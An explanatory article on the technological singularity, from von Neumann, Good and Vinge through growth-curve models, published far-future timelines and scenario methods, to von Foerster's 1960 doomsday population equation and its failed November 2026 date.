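# The technological singularity and forecasts of technology to the year 10,000 and beyond

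## What a technological singularity is

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technical progress becomes so fast that human affairs change beyond what earlier people could foresee. In most versions, people build artificial intelligence (AI) that is better than people at designing machines, and the pace of invention then no longer depends on human brains. Anyone who forecasts technology over centuries has to take a position on the singularity, because it would bring about in a few years the changes that other forecasters expect to take centuries.

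The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. The function 1/x has a singularity at zero, where it is undefined, and its value grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero. Some writers on technology borrowed the idea of runaway growth and others the idea of an undefined point, which is one reason they often misunderstand each other.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and of computer design, died in February 1957. In a memorial article, *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanisław Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Later writers credit von Neumann with the idea of a technological singularity because of this one sentence. It gives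 no date for the singularity and does not refer to thinking machines, and the wording is Ulam's, from memory. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft of the article in haste to meet a deadline.

In the same article, Ulam writes that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were amazingly correct. After 1945, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come.

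Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educate it, teach it how it is made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, meaning far faster progress than any science had ever seen. His guess for the date, "for what it is worth", was 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought it probably did not.

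Three years later, Good (1965) published the version that people still quote, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

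Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the term "singularity" to the creation of superhuman intelligence in an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) opens with the forecast that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly after. An acquaintance had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge added specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he thought superhuman intelligence could also come from large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain.

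Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong, which few forecasts in this field do. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work. People would own very powerful machines, but none would become conscious.

### Three claims under one word

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature. Most of the argument is about three claims, and a person can accept any one and reject the other two. The *formula claim* is that some quantity, such as population or economic output, follows an equation that reaches infinity at a definite date. The *feedback claim* is that machines will improve machines, with each round faster or larger than the last. The *prediction limit* is the claim that people living before some event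 cannot foresee what will follow it.

A model by the economist Michael Kremer satisfies the formula claim without any thinking machines. As Sandberg sets it out, people live at subsistence level, so better technology means more people, and more people means more inventors. Put together, these assumptions make the growth rate of the population proportional to the population itself, and in symbols

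dL/dt = cL²,

where L is the population and c a constant. The solution goes to infinity in finite time. It also leaves nothing in the dark before then, since the equation yields a population figure for every earlier year.

Feedback need not lead to infinity. Suppose that an AI system designs its successor once a year, and that a system of capability A produces one of capability A + A². Starting from 1, the capabilities run 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but capability is finite in every year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves more generally that if each trip round the loop takes some minimum time, capability stays finite at every date, however large the gain per trip. Feedback need not be unforeseeable either. If each machine is 10 percent better than the one that designed it, with one generation a year, machines are improving machines,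 but their capability grows as predictably as savings at a fixed rate of compound interest.

The idea of a prediction limit is older than computers. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote about "singular points", at which prediction becomes impossible. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his example of a traveller on a watershed, where an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys he goes down into. Machines could create such a limit without accelerating progress or improving themselves. In what Sandberg calls a "linear takeover", human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If people are at 100, machines start at 10 and human engineers add 2 points a year, the machines draw level after 45 years. From then on, people have to guess at the decisions of minds better than their own.

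Vinge's essay combines accelerating progress, machines that create better machines on ever shorter time scales, and what he called "an opaque wall across the future". He was clear that superhuman intelligence mattered most, and wrote that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2 after one year, 4 after two and 1,024 after ten, but it never reaches infinity.

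In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes one year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doublings end after 1 year, 1½ years, 1¾ years and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 2, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The curve is 2/(2 − t), with t in years. It passes 1,024 about seventeen hours before the end of the second year and has no value at t = 2, which is the formula's *finite-time singularity*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces a scenario that would produce such growth to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In this scenario, machines do the research that doubles the speed of computers, so every doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, and the next doubling takes them half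 the time.

A finite-time singularity is a property of an equation, not of the world. Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought it plausible that progress would become infinite. When a model produces an infinity, physicists usually conclude that it omits something that becomes dominant before that point, and growth theorists can interpret the infinities in their own models the same way.

A logistic curve starts like exponential growth and levels off at a ceiling. Its equation is

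dX/dt = r(K − X)X,

where K is the ceiling and r sets the pace. While X is small the bracket hardly changes and growth is nearly exponential. Growth in absolute terms is fastest when X reaches half of K, and after that it slows. Sandberg's example is knowledge in a universe that holds only a finite number of useful facts, where each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

These shapes are easy to tell apart on a full graph, but a forecaster has only the beginning of the graph. The following table compares three quantities that start at 100 and initially grow by 2 percent a year, compounded continuously.

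| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 110.5 | 111.1 | 110.5 |
| 10 | 122.1 | 125.0 | 121.9 |
| 25 | 164.9 | 200.0 | 162.2 |
| 45 | 246.0 | 1,000.0 | 232.0 |
| 49 | 266.4 | 5,000.0 | 248.2 |
| 100 | 738.9 | no value | 506.2 |

A measurement error of 3 percent would hide every difference in the first ten years and would still hide the ceiling after twenty-five, because the term in the equations that eventually dominates, bending the curve up or down, starts out tiny. A hyperbola, like an exponential, can also turn out to be the early part of a curve that levels off, so a good fit to past data does not rule out a later ceiling.

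Knowing that growth is faster than exponential is not enough to date a singularity. In the equation dx/dt = kxʳ, x grows exponentially when r is 1 and reaches infinity in a finite time when r is above 1. If growth starts at 2 percent a year, x reaches infinity after 50 years with r = 2, after 500 with r = 1.1, and after 5,000 with r = 1.01. After 25 years, x is 1.670 times its starting size with r = 1.1 and 1.651 times with r = 1.01, compared with 1.649 times under exponential growth. If growth began in 2026, a difference of about 1 percent in the data after 25 years would separate a singularity in 2526 from one in 7026.

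### Four spans and a wall

Forecasts of the far future cover such different lengths of time that it makes sense to separate them into four spans: to 2100, to the year 3000, to the year 10,000, and to a million years from now. From 2026, the first three last 74, 974 and 7,974 years. Going back equally far leads to 1952, when companies had only just begun to sell computers; to 1052, shortly before the Norman conquest of England; and to about 5950 BC, more than two thousand years before the invention of writing. Modern humans did not exist a million years ago.

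How much the choice of growth curve matters depends on the time span. If year 0 of the table is 2026, the hyperbolic formula gives no meaningful values from 2076 onward. In 2100 the exponential quantity is about 439 and the logistic one is 365, a difference a planner could tolerate. By 3000 the logistic quantity is at its ceiling of 1,000, while the exponential one is 29 billion.

The prediction limit undermines a long timeline more than any of this, because it does more than widen the range of possible answers. If Vinge was right about both the limit and its date, it arrives no later than 2030, and all four spans fall almost entirely after it. If he was right about the limit but wrong about the date, a timeline can be sound up to the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and every later entry is a guess about what minds beyond human understanding will decide to do. Good recognized this problem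 in 1965, when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point against forecasters who trust in smooth curves. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A forecaster who extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict something about 2099 contradicts the strong form of the prediction limit, because he is trying to outguess a superior mind. He also contradicts the strong form of the feedback claim, because machines that think at the speed of transistors would not keep to a schedule that human engineers set.

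How much the wall hides is debatable. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong form of the claim, that the future is absolutely unpredictable, with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. A spectator who could not play that well could still have bet safely on Deep Blue against a club player, and could have been certain that its bishops would move only diagonally. Similarly, some statements about the far future depend very little on what superior minds choose. Sandberg points out that because nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so its use of material resources cannot keep growing exponentially forever, however clever it is. Later in the same essay, Vinge himself describes minds beyond the wall, which copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster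 than speech.

A singularity could still invalidate the ordinary kind of timeline entry, which places a particular invention in a particular century. Such an entry can stand if the forecaster assumes that no superhuman intelligence arrives first, but the forecast is then conditional on that assumption. Readers need to know how likely the assumption is before they can judge how much to rely on the date.

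## Published timelines from 2030 to a million years ahead

According to Future Timeline (2017), a website that covers the present day to the end of the universe, the London writer William James Fox started the project in 2008 with a brief list of predictions. A small team now writes it, with ideas from outside contributors. The site is a single timeline of dated events, and it continues past the point where Vinge said forecasting would hit a wall. In Future Timeline's *2040-2049*, the entry for 2045 takes its date from Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who predicted the singularity for that year. Fox's team considers him too optimistic about many details, and in their 2045 AI is only beginning to reshape society. By the year 3000 in their timeline, the singularity has been making people rich for centuries. The team still gives dates for new machines, and even for the decline of a religion,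 which assumes that people today can predict what superhuman minds will do and when.

### Where the dates come from

The Long Now Foundation encourages people to think 10,000 years ahead. In *Beyond 10,000 AD*, a post on the foundation's website, Brown (2011) quoted the timeline's description of itself as "part fact and part fiction". The factual part consists of trends in computing, medicine, the environment and world politics, and the timeline's team gives references where it can.

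Other timelines draw on a range of sources. In 2005, Ian Neild and Ian Pearson compiled a technology timeline for British Telecom from science reports around the world. The items Elon University reproduces for 2046 to 2150 include time travel for humans, and faster-than-light travel by 2100. For the webcomic xkcd's *Future Timeline*, Randall Munroe searched Google for phrases such as "by the year 2012" and took each year's events from the first page of results. The entries for 2012 include the apocalypse and flying cars on the market. FlowingData describes a timeline that draws on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. It reaches a couple of centuries ahead, but the reviewer thought there was too little betting to trust it much. J. R. Mooneyham hoped science-fiction writers would use his timeline, *An Illustrated Speculative Timeline of Future Technology and Social Change*,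 as a starting point. Its material after 2600 largely extends trends and storylines from earlier entries.

Video makers also draw on the written timelines. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted the description of a video that follows AI from 2030 to beyond the year 10,000. Its maker lists Fox's website, Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and books by the physicist Michio Kaku as sources. Fox's team took the 2045 date from Kurzweil, so a viewer who finds it in the video, on the website and in Kurzweil's book has found only one independent forecast.

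Within Fox's timeline, the dates have very different origins. The following table sorts fifteen entries.

| Year | Entry | Origin | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Europa Clipper reaches Jupiter's moon Europa | Scheduled project | NASA's flight plan |
| 2030 | A radio message reaches Luyten's Star | Physical calculation | Distance of 12.4 light years; sent in October 2017 |
| 2045 | AI begins to reshape human society | Expert statement | Kurzweil's date for the singularity |
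| 2100 | 13 of the world's 20 largest cities are African | Extrapolated trend | Population growth |
| 2200 | Most people no longer need to work | Extrapolated trend | Falling working hours |
| 2210 | A global effort brings back extinct species | Invention | No reference |
| 2220 | Computers reach the limits that physics sets | Expert statement | A remark in a popular book |
| 2227 | Pluto comes closer to the Sun than Neptune | Physical calculation | The two orbits |
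| 2240 | Christianity is fading from American culture | Extrapolated trend | A Gallup poll |
| 8113 | Someone opens the Crypt of Civilization, a time capsule in Georgia, USA | Scheduled project | The founder's instructions |
| 30,000 | AI spacecraft reach the centre of the galaxy | Invention | Travel time below the speed of light |
| 32,000 | A satellite from 1965 falls back to Earth | Physical calculation | Slow decay of its orbit |
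| 1,000,000 | Humanity's descendants harness the energy of the whole galaxy | Invention | None beyond the general idea |
| 3,000,000 | Earth's day is a minute longer | Physical calculation | Tidal friction |
| 10,000,000 | The human Y chromosome disappears | Extrapolated trend | Past loss of genes |

An entry's distance in the future is a poor guide to how well evidence supports it. Future Timeline's *2030-2039* includes the arrival of the message at Luyten's Star, which depends only on the speed of light and needs no further human action. The time capsule has an equally precise date. Its founder, Thornwell Jacobs, counted 6,177 years back to the start of the Egyptian calendar and chose to have the room opened after another 6,177. But whether it is opened on that date depends on the people alive in 8113.

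Some entries combine a well-supported number with a poorly supported date. In its entry for 2220, Future Timeline's *The Far Future* puts the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer at 5.425 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, a figure from a physics paper in *Nature*. The paper does not forecast when anyone will build such a machine. *The Far Future* bases the date on a remark in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* that "we'll get there in a couple of centuries".

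Other entries rely on earlier ones. The end of employment in 2200 extends a decline in working hours to 20 a week by 2100, a figure referenced to the timeline's own entry for 2099. One reference for the life of leisure that follows is an episode of *Star Trek*. Crewed starships leave between 2200 and 2225 because their antimatter fuel has become plentiful, a forecast based on a trend line that starts in the timeline's entry for 2130. World output of antimatter rises from one gram to tens of kilotonnes a year in a century. That is an increase by a factor of at least ten billion, which requires sustained growth of 26 percent a year, or a doubling every three years. Even with perfectly efficient production, the final year's output would take about 3,000 times as much energy as humanity uses in a year today.

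The research behind a timeline entry can also be retracted after the entry is published. Future Timeline's *22nd century* puts room-temperature superconductors in wide use by 2110 and traces them back to 2020, when researchers reported one that worked at 15°C under enormous pressure. *Nature* had published the paper, but retracted it in 2022.

The date forecast for the Y chromosome's disappearance assumes that it loses genes at a constant rate. It lost 1,393 of its 1,438 genes in 300 million years, or one every 215,000 years, and at that rate the remaining 45 would last another 9.7 million years. But most of the loss came early. In *Strict evolutionary conservation followed rapid gene loss on human and rhesus Y chromosomes*, Hughes and colleagues (2012) compared the human chromosome with that of the rhesus monkey, whose ancestors parted from ours about 25 million years ago, and found that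 the human line had lost only one of the original genes since then.

### After the year 10,000

Forecasts of new technology become scarcer as the timeline goes on. Four of the six entries for 2200 to 2249 depend on machines or techniques that do not exist yet. Three of the nine entries for 3000 to 8703 are new achievements in science or engineering: a shell around the Sun, a particle accelerator around the Solar System, and the completion of computer science. The last of these is dated 4000.

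Future Timeline's *Beyond* covers 10,000 to 900,000 AD in seventeen entries. Only one, about the AI ships at the centre of the galaxy, forecasts new technology. Ten describe natural events, such as exploding stars, a comet's return and an eruption at Yellowstone. The other six are about things that people made or released in the twentieth century or around 2000: the satellite, the two Voyager probes, a radio message, the radiation at Chernobyl and a greenhouse gas. Of the 36 headings from a million years onwards in Future Timeline's *Beyond 1,000,000 AD*, only the first is about technology.

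Fox's team expects invention to continue, and its entry for the Y chromosome treats travel between galaxies as routine. But the team eventually has no basis for dating inventions, while it can still calculate dates from the physics of orbits and tides. In three entries, Earth's day is one second longer by 52,000 AD, one minute longer by 3,000,000 and one hour longer by 180,000,000. All three dates follow from assuming that the day lengthens by a constant two thousandths of a second per century.

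These forecasts of natural events all assume that nobody interferes, which the technology in Fox's timeline makes doubtful. By the year 30,000, trillions of self-copying ships are turning planets into computers, but an aluminium sphere from 1965 is still circling Earth, and it burns up as predicted 2,000 years later. The team notices the problem in places. A footnote suggests that a giant structure around the Sun may protect the Solar System from a burst of gamma rays, and the Yellowstone entry allows that people may by then control the Earth's mantle.

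The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote a story about this kind of interference. In *The Last Judgment* (1927), people take so much power from the tides that they slow the Earth's rotation. Once the day is longer than the month, the tides draw the Moon inwards instead of pushing it away, and eventually it breaks up and destroys life on Earth. Descendants of the human colonists on Venus tell the story some forty million years from now. Haldane used the same tidal physics as the modern entries on the length of the day.

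Olaf Stapledon, a British philosopher, went much further in his novel *Last and First Men* (1930), which follows eighteen human species over two billion years. There, too, the Moon falls towards the Earth, and people have to move to Venus and much later to Neptune. Stapledon wrote in his preface that he was trying to create a myth, not to prophesy, which he thought futile except in the simplest matters.

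Wikipedia's "Timeline of the far future" keeps mostly to what science can calculate. According to Slashdot's *How Long Will Life Exist on Earth?*, a Londoner named Nick Webb started the article on 22 December 2010 with 33 events that he thought could be predicted "with a comfortable level of accuracy". Since then, 1,533 editors have expanded it to 160 events. Many entries are ranges. The star Betelgeuse, for example, will probably have exploded at some time between 10,000 and a million years from now, whereas Fox's team writes that it has exploded by 100,000 AD. Where scientists disagree, the timeline can list alternatives that a single storyline would have to choose between, such as four possible layouts for the next supercontinent.

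### Revised entries

Entries about the near future go out of date as plans change. In April 2018, the home page of Future Timeline listed the Russian probe Venera-D as arriving at Venus in 2027, but Russia has since postponed the launch to the 2030s.

New data can also change the basis of an entry. In February 2025, Future Timeline updated an older forecast that leatherback turtle populations will have collapsed by 2032. The graph behind the forecast previously used data from a single beach in Indonesia, and it now covers most of the world's nesting sites. The team also adds new entries. Around November 2025, it added one on the first age of interstellar travel to the page that begins in 2200.

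Timeline entries for the near future are the most likely to be corrected in response to news, such as an announcement that a space probe will be late. No such news will prompt a correction to the entry for ships in 30,000 AD, so it could stay the same for decades without becoming any more reliable. Dates for natural events far in the future do sometimes improve when a star is measured again. Fox's team still lists the star Gliese 710 as passing the Sun in 1,400,000 AD at a distance of 1.1 light years, but newer measurements put the passage about 1.29 million years from now, at a sixth of a light year.

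### Scenarios and trajectories

Researchers who study the long-term future usually work with several possible futures at once. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Jacob Haqq-Misra, George Profitiliotis and Ravi Kopparapu, 2025) describes ten scenarios for Earth 1,000 years from now, to give astronomers examples of what to look for when they search for signs of technology on distant planets.

Builders of such scenarios often start with a few factors, such as population, energy use and form of government, and a few values for each. Three factors with three values each give 27 combinations. They then discard the inconsistent ones, such as soaring energy use on an Earth whose people have given up industry, and develop the rest into full descriptions. Haqq-Misra and his co-authors took particular care over this last stage, working out how people in each scenario would meet their needs, and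 from that what technology they would have and what a distant astronomer could detect.

In three of the ten scenarios, civilisation is stable and does not grow. In two it has collapsed and then stabilised, and in one it alternates between growth and collapse. It is still growing in the other four, but in only one of them fast enough that it might expand to other stars. Three of the ten Earths have extensive technology, yet the light from their atmospheres would look just like that of Earth before agriculture. Fox's timeline gives a single line of events, which resembles the scenario with rapid growth, and leaves out the other nine.

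The number of scenarios of each type depends on which factors the authors chose and how finely they divided them, so one scenario of rapid expansion out of ten does not imply a probability of one in ten. Splitting that scenario into two versions, one with a single government and one with many, would produce two scenarios of rapid expansion out of eleven without making rapid expansion any more likely.

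A scenario can show whether a description is consistent and what else would have to be true. Fox's ships at the centre of the galaxy do poorly on this test. The timeline puts the centre 27,000 to 28,000 light years away. Even if the ships left as early as 2100, they would have 27,900 years for the journey, so they would need to average at least 97 percent of the speed of light, and slightly more than the speed of light if the distance is 28,000 light years. They are also supposed to stop at stars and planets along the way to gather material and copy themselves. A later arrival date would remove the contradiction, but it would not show how likely the voyage is.

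Seth Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, sorted whole paths through the future into four broad classes:

- In *status quo* trajectories, civilisation stays broadly as it is now into the distant future.
- In *catastrophe* trajectories, one or more events do it serious harm.
- In *technological transformation* trajectories, radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course.
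- In *astronomical* trajectories, it expands beyond Earth into the accessible parts of the cosmos.

A single history can pass through several of these classes. Fox's timeline goes from technological transformation to astronomical expansion, Haldane's people suffer a catastrophe on one planet after settling another, and Stapledon's eighteen species experience all four. Baum and his co-authors thought the status quo was unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because the Sun's evolution and other astronomical processes will eventually change the conditions for life on Earth. They considered several trajectories in each of the other classes possible, a forecast that is much less specific than a timeline but also much less likely to be wrong.

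### Ten steps at 80 percent each

A dated line of events is fragile because each new step is another chance for the story to fail. Suppose that AI ships can reach the centre of the galaxy only if all of the following happen:

1. People build AI that can run a starship without them.
2. No catastrophe ends the project early.
3. Someone finds a way to produce enough fuel.
4. The ships survive dust and radiation at high speed.
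5. They can slow down when they arrive somewhere.
6. They can build copies of themselves from raw rock.
7. The copies remain accurate over thousands of generations.
8. The machines keep the goal of travelling on.
9. Whoever is in charge at home lets them continue.
10. Nobody else in the galaxy stops them.

Give each step a probability of 80 percent, on the assumption that all the earlier ones have succeeded. The probability of the whole story is then

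P = 0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107.

The chance falls to 51 percent after three steps, 21 percent after seven and about 11 percent after ten. After twenty steps it would be about 1 percent. To reach even odds with ten steps, a forecaster would need to be 93 percent sure of each.

Adding dates makes the whole timeline even less likely to be right. Suppose each step, if it happens at all, has an even chance of falling in the century the timeline gives for it. Each step then has a 40 percent chance of happening on time, and the chance that all ten do is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500.

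The multiplication is valid only if each 80 percent assumes the earlier steps have happened. If a forecaster judges each step on its own, the chance of all ten happening could be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent, depending on how the steps are connected. It would be 80 percent if the same circumstances decided all ten, for example if an AI capable enough for the first step could also solve every later problem. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion may well think this, but they would still have to argue for it, because the timeline does not show which steps depend on the same circumstances.

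The arithmetic also applies only to chains of events in which each depends on the one before. Many of Fox's entries are unrelated. For example, Pluto's crossing inside Neptune's orbit doesn't depend on whether Christianity declines in America. If ten separate entries each have a probability of 80 percent, we can expect eight to come true, even though the chance that all ten do may be small. So the timeline could be mostly right and still be badly wrong about any event that depends on a long series of others.

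People tend to misjudge this because extra detail makes a story easier to believe. In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) reported an experiment with professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second forecast included a reason for the break, and the forecasters gave it the higher probability, even though it requires an additional event and so cannot be more probable than the first.

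## Curves fitted to population and economic history

A forecaster who extends a curve assumes only that the equation describing the past will also describe the future. The forecast doesn't depend on a long chain of separate events, as a dated timeline does, but it fails if the equation stops holding. The best-known example is a forecast of the world's population, and the date it gave has passed.

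### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, *Science* published *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), an article by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students. Biologists of the time usually assumed that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so the more flies there are, the fewer offspring each one raises, and their number follows a logistic curve. The three argued that people might be different because they can communicate and work together against hunger and disease. Each additional person would then make life a little safer for the others, and the growth rate would rise with the population.

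Let N be the number of people and a the growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per person per year. The authors assumed that

a = a₀N^(1/k),

where a₀ and k are constants. The population then grows by

dN/dt = aN = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

Dividing both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives

kN^(−1/k) = a₀(t₀ − t),

where t₀ is a constant of integration. As t approaches t₀, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and the left-hand side can do the same only if N goes to infinity. The authors called t₀ "doomsday". Solving for N gives

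N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

To find the constants they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to copy another. They then used least squares, which picks the constants that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

with a margin of 5.5 years either way on the date. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. Because k is so close to 1, the population grows almost in proportion to N², as in Kremer's model.

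The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, but with a margin of 5.5 years the exact day was not meaningful. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that the choice of the 13th, a Friday in 2026, was a joke because it is von Foerster's birthday.

Each doubling of the population on this curve takes 50.3 percent of the time left, because the population doubles when the years remaining fall to 2^(−1/k), or 49.7 percent, of their earlier number. The published article gives 44.5 percent instead of 50.3, which doesn't follow from its own equation. The correct figure makes the doubling time in 1960 about 34 years instead of 30. The actual population took just under 40 years to double from its 1960 level.

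One day before doomsday, the equation gives 62 trillion people, or one for every 2.2 square metres of land. The authors predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, since for two thousand years people had always found the technology to feed themselves.

The next table compares the equation with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Doomsday equation | Actual population |
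|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.2 |

The equation forecast population well for more than thirty years. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), in the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many demographers' projections. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (2010), the mathematician Brad Willms looked at the halfway point and found that the population in 1994 was slightly ahead of schedule. By 2010 the data no longer supported the equation.

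Writers disagree about when the forecast failed. The Slate Star Codex post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) puts it in 1960, while most newspapers give 1993. The dates differ because the growth rate fell below the forecast long before the total population did. The equation requires an annual growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining until the singularity, which is 1.5 percent in 1960, 2.9 percent in 1993 and 14 percent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and fell below the required rate in the mid-1970s. By then the population was 13 percent ahead of the curve, so the total did not fall below the forecast until about twenty years later.

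### Charlemagne, Elizabeth and Napoleon

Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that, using the population figures available in their time, Charlemagne would have predicted the date of doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Von Foerster and colleagues put their own error at about ten years. The claim is often misreported. For example, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, say that Charlemagne would have expected a singularity 300 years after his own time, which would be around 1100.

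The article doesn't show the calculation. It also measures these errors against 2026, a date that comes from the same equation, so the claim could show at most that the fit was stable over time. Modern data suggest that the fit wasn't stable. Yakovenko fitted estimates from 10,000 BC onwards and found that until about 1700 the population followed a much slower curve, with its singularity in the year 3130. On these figures, a forecast by Elizabeth, who died in 1603, would have been about eleven centuries later than 2026.

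Run backwards, the equation gives a population of about 200,000 a million years ago, which is not absurd. But it also puts the first human being 200 billion years in the past, and the paper pointed out that even astronomers had never proposed a universe that old.

### Friday 13 November 2026

About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026, the forecast date. In Poland, Geekweek's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026) called the forecast completely wrong and reported that dozens of countries now worry about having too few births. It cited a United Nations projection that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084. RMF24's *Koniec świata w piątek 13 listopada 2026 roku?* added that the number of children under 15 had peaked in 2021.

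The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers to find out how seriously he had meant the forecast. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria and remained a showman in public. *Science* printed letters from mathematicians and demographers who, according to Antena 3's *Apocalipsa* (2026), called the work ridiculous, and von Foerster and his coauthors defended every step. He once wrote a withering reply to a letter and had to revise it in a hurry when the editor told him the letter was a joke. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) had already reported that he did not believe the forecast literally. He wanted people to hold their numbers steady with a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", and, though he had three children himself, suggested heavy taxes on families with more than two.

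The forecast was conditional on the population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years, and the authors wanted people to prevent that by cutting the birth rate by about half. The global birth rate is now a little less than half of what it was in 1960, and MacEachern concludes that von Foerster "was proven right". That is a fair judgment of his advice, but nothing in the equation indicated that growth would stop accelerating within the decade. A reader in 1960 who wanted to know whether the condition would hold had to look at contraception and schools.

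### More people, more ideas

To explain why one equation fit so well for so long, most economists start from the feedback between population and invention that Kremer (1993) modelled in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

In a simple version, output is A√N, where A is the level of technology and N is the population. The square root reflects the fixed amount of land, since doubling the number of farmers doesn't double the harvest. Income per person is A/√N. More children survive when income is above subsistence and fewer when it is below, so income stays at subsistence and N grows in proportion to A². If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, and any number of people can use the same idea, the growth rate of A depends on the total number of people. If that rate is gN, the population grows at a rate of 2gN, which is proportional to the population itself.

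Kremer tested this model on societies that had no contact with each other. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If the model is right, the places that started with more people should have progressed faster, and they did. By the time European ships arrived, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The order fits the model, but this is not a strong test because it compares only five places, which also differ in climate, crops and animals.

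The assumption that technology increased population rather than living standards has better evidence behind it. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries in the centuries before 1500 and found that those with better land and technology had denser populations but not noticeably richer ones. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, built a model around the fact that living standards hardly rose for thousands of years and then rose enormously in less than two centuries.

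Other mechanisms lead to the same equation as Kremer's, so a good fit cannot show that his is the right one. Von Foerster explained the equation by cooperation. Bellina and colleagues get it by making growth proportional to the number of pairs that people can form, N(N − 1)/2, which is close to N²/2. Of the three explanations, only Kremer's gives a reason for growth to slow down when people become rich, because it relies on parents turning extra income into extra surviving children.

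Around the world, parents eventually stopped responding to higher output by having more children. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the *demographic transition*. The Czech public broadcaster ČT24 lists the usual explanations: family planning, longer education and careers for women, better contraception, the cost of raising children in cities, and lower child mortality, which means parents no longer need many births to be sure that a few children reach adulthood. More people still had more ideas, and those ideas still raised output, but the extra output now raised incomes instead of the population.

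Even without this change, the curve would have failed before the date of its singularity, because pregnancy and childhood take time. For 2020, the equation gives a population that doubles every three and a half years. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics. In that paper, the hyperbola is an approximation that holds only while the feedback from population size to growth is weak, and the feedback is strong near the singularity.

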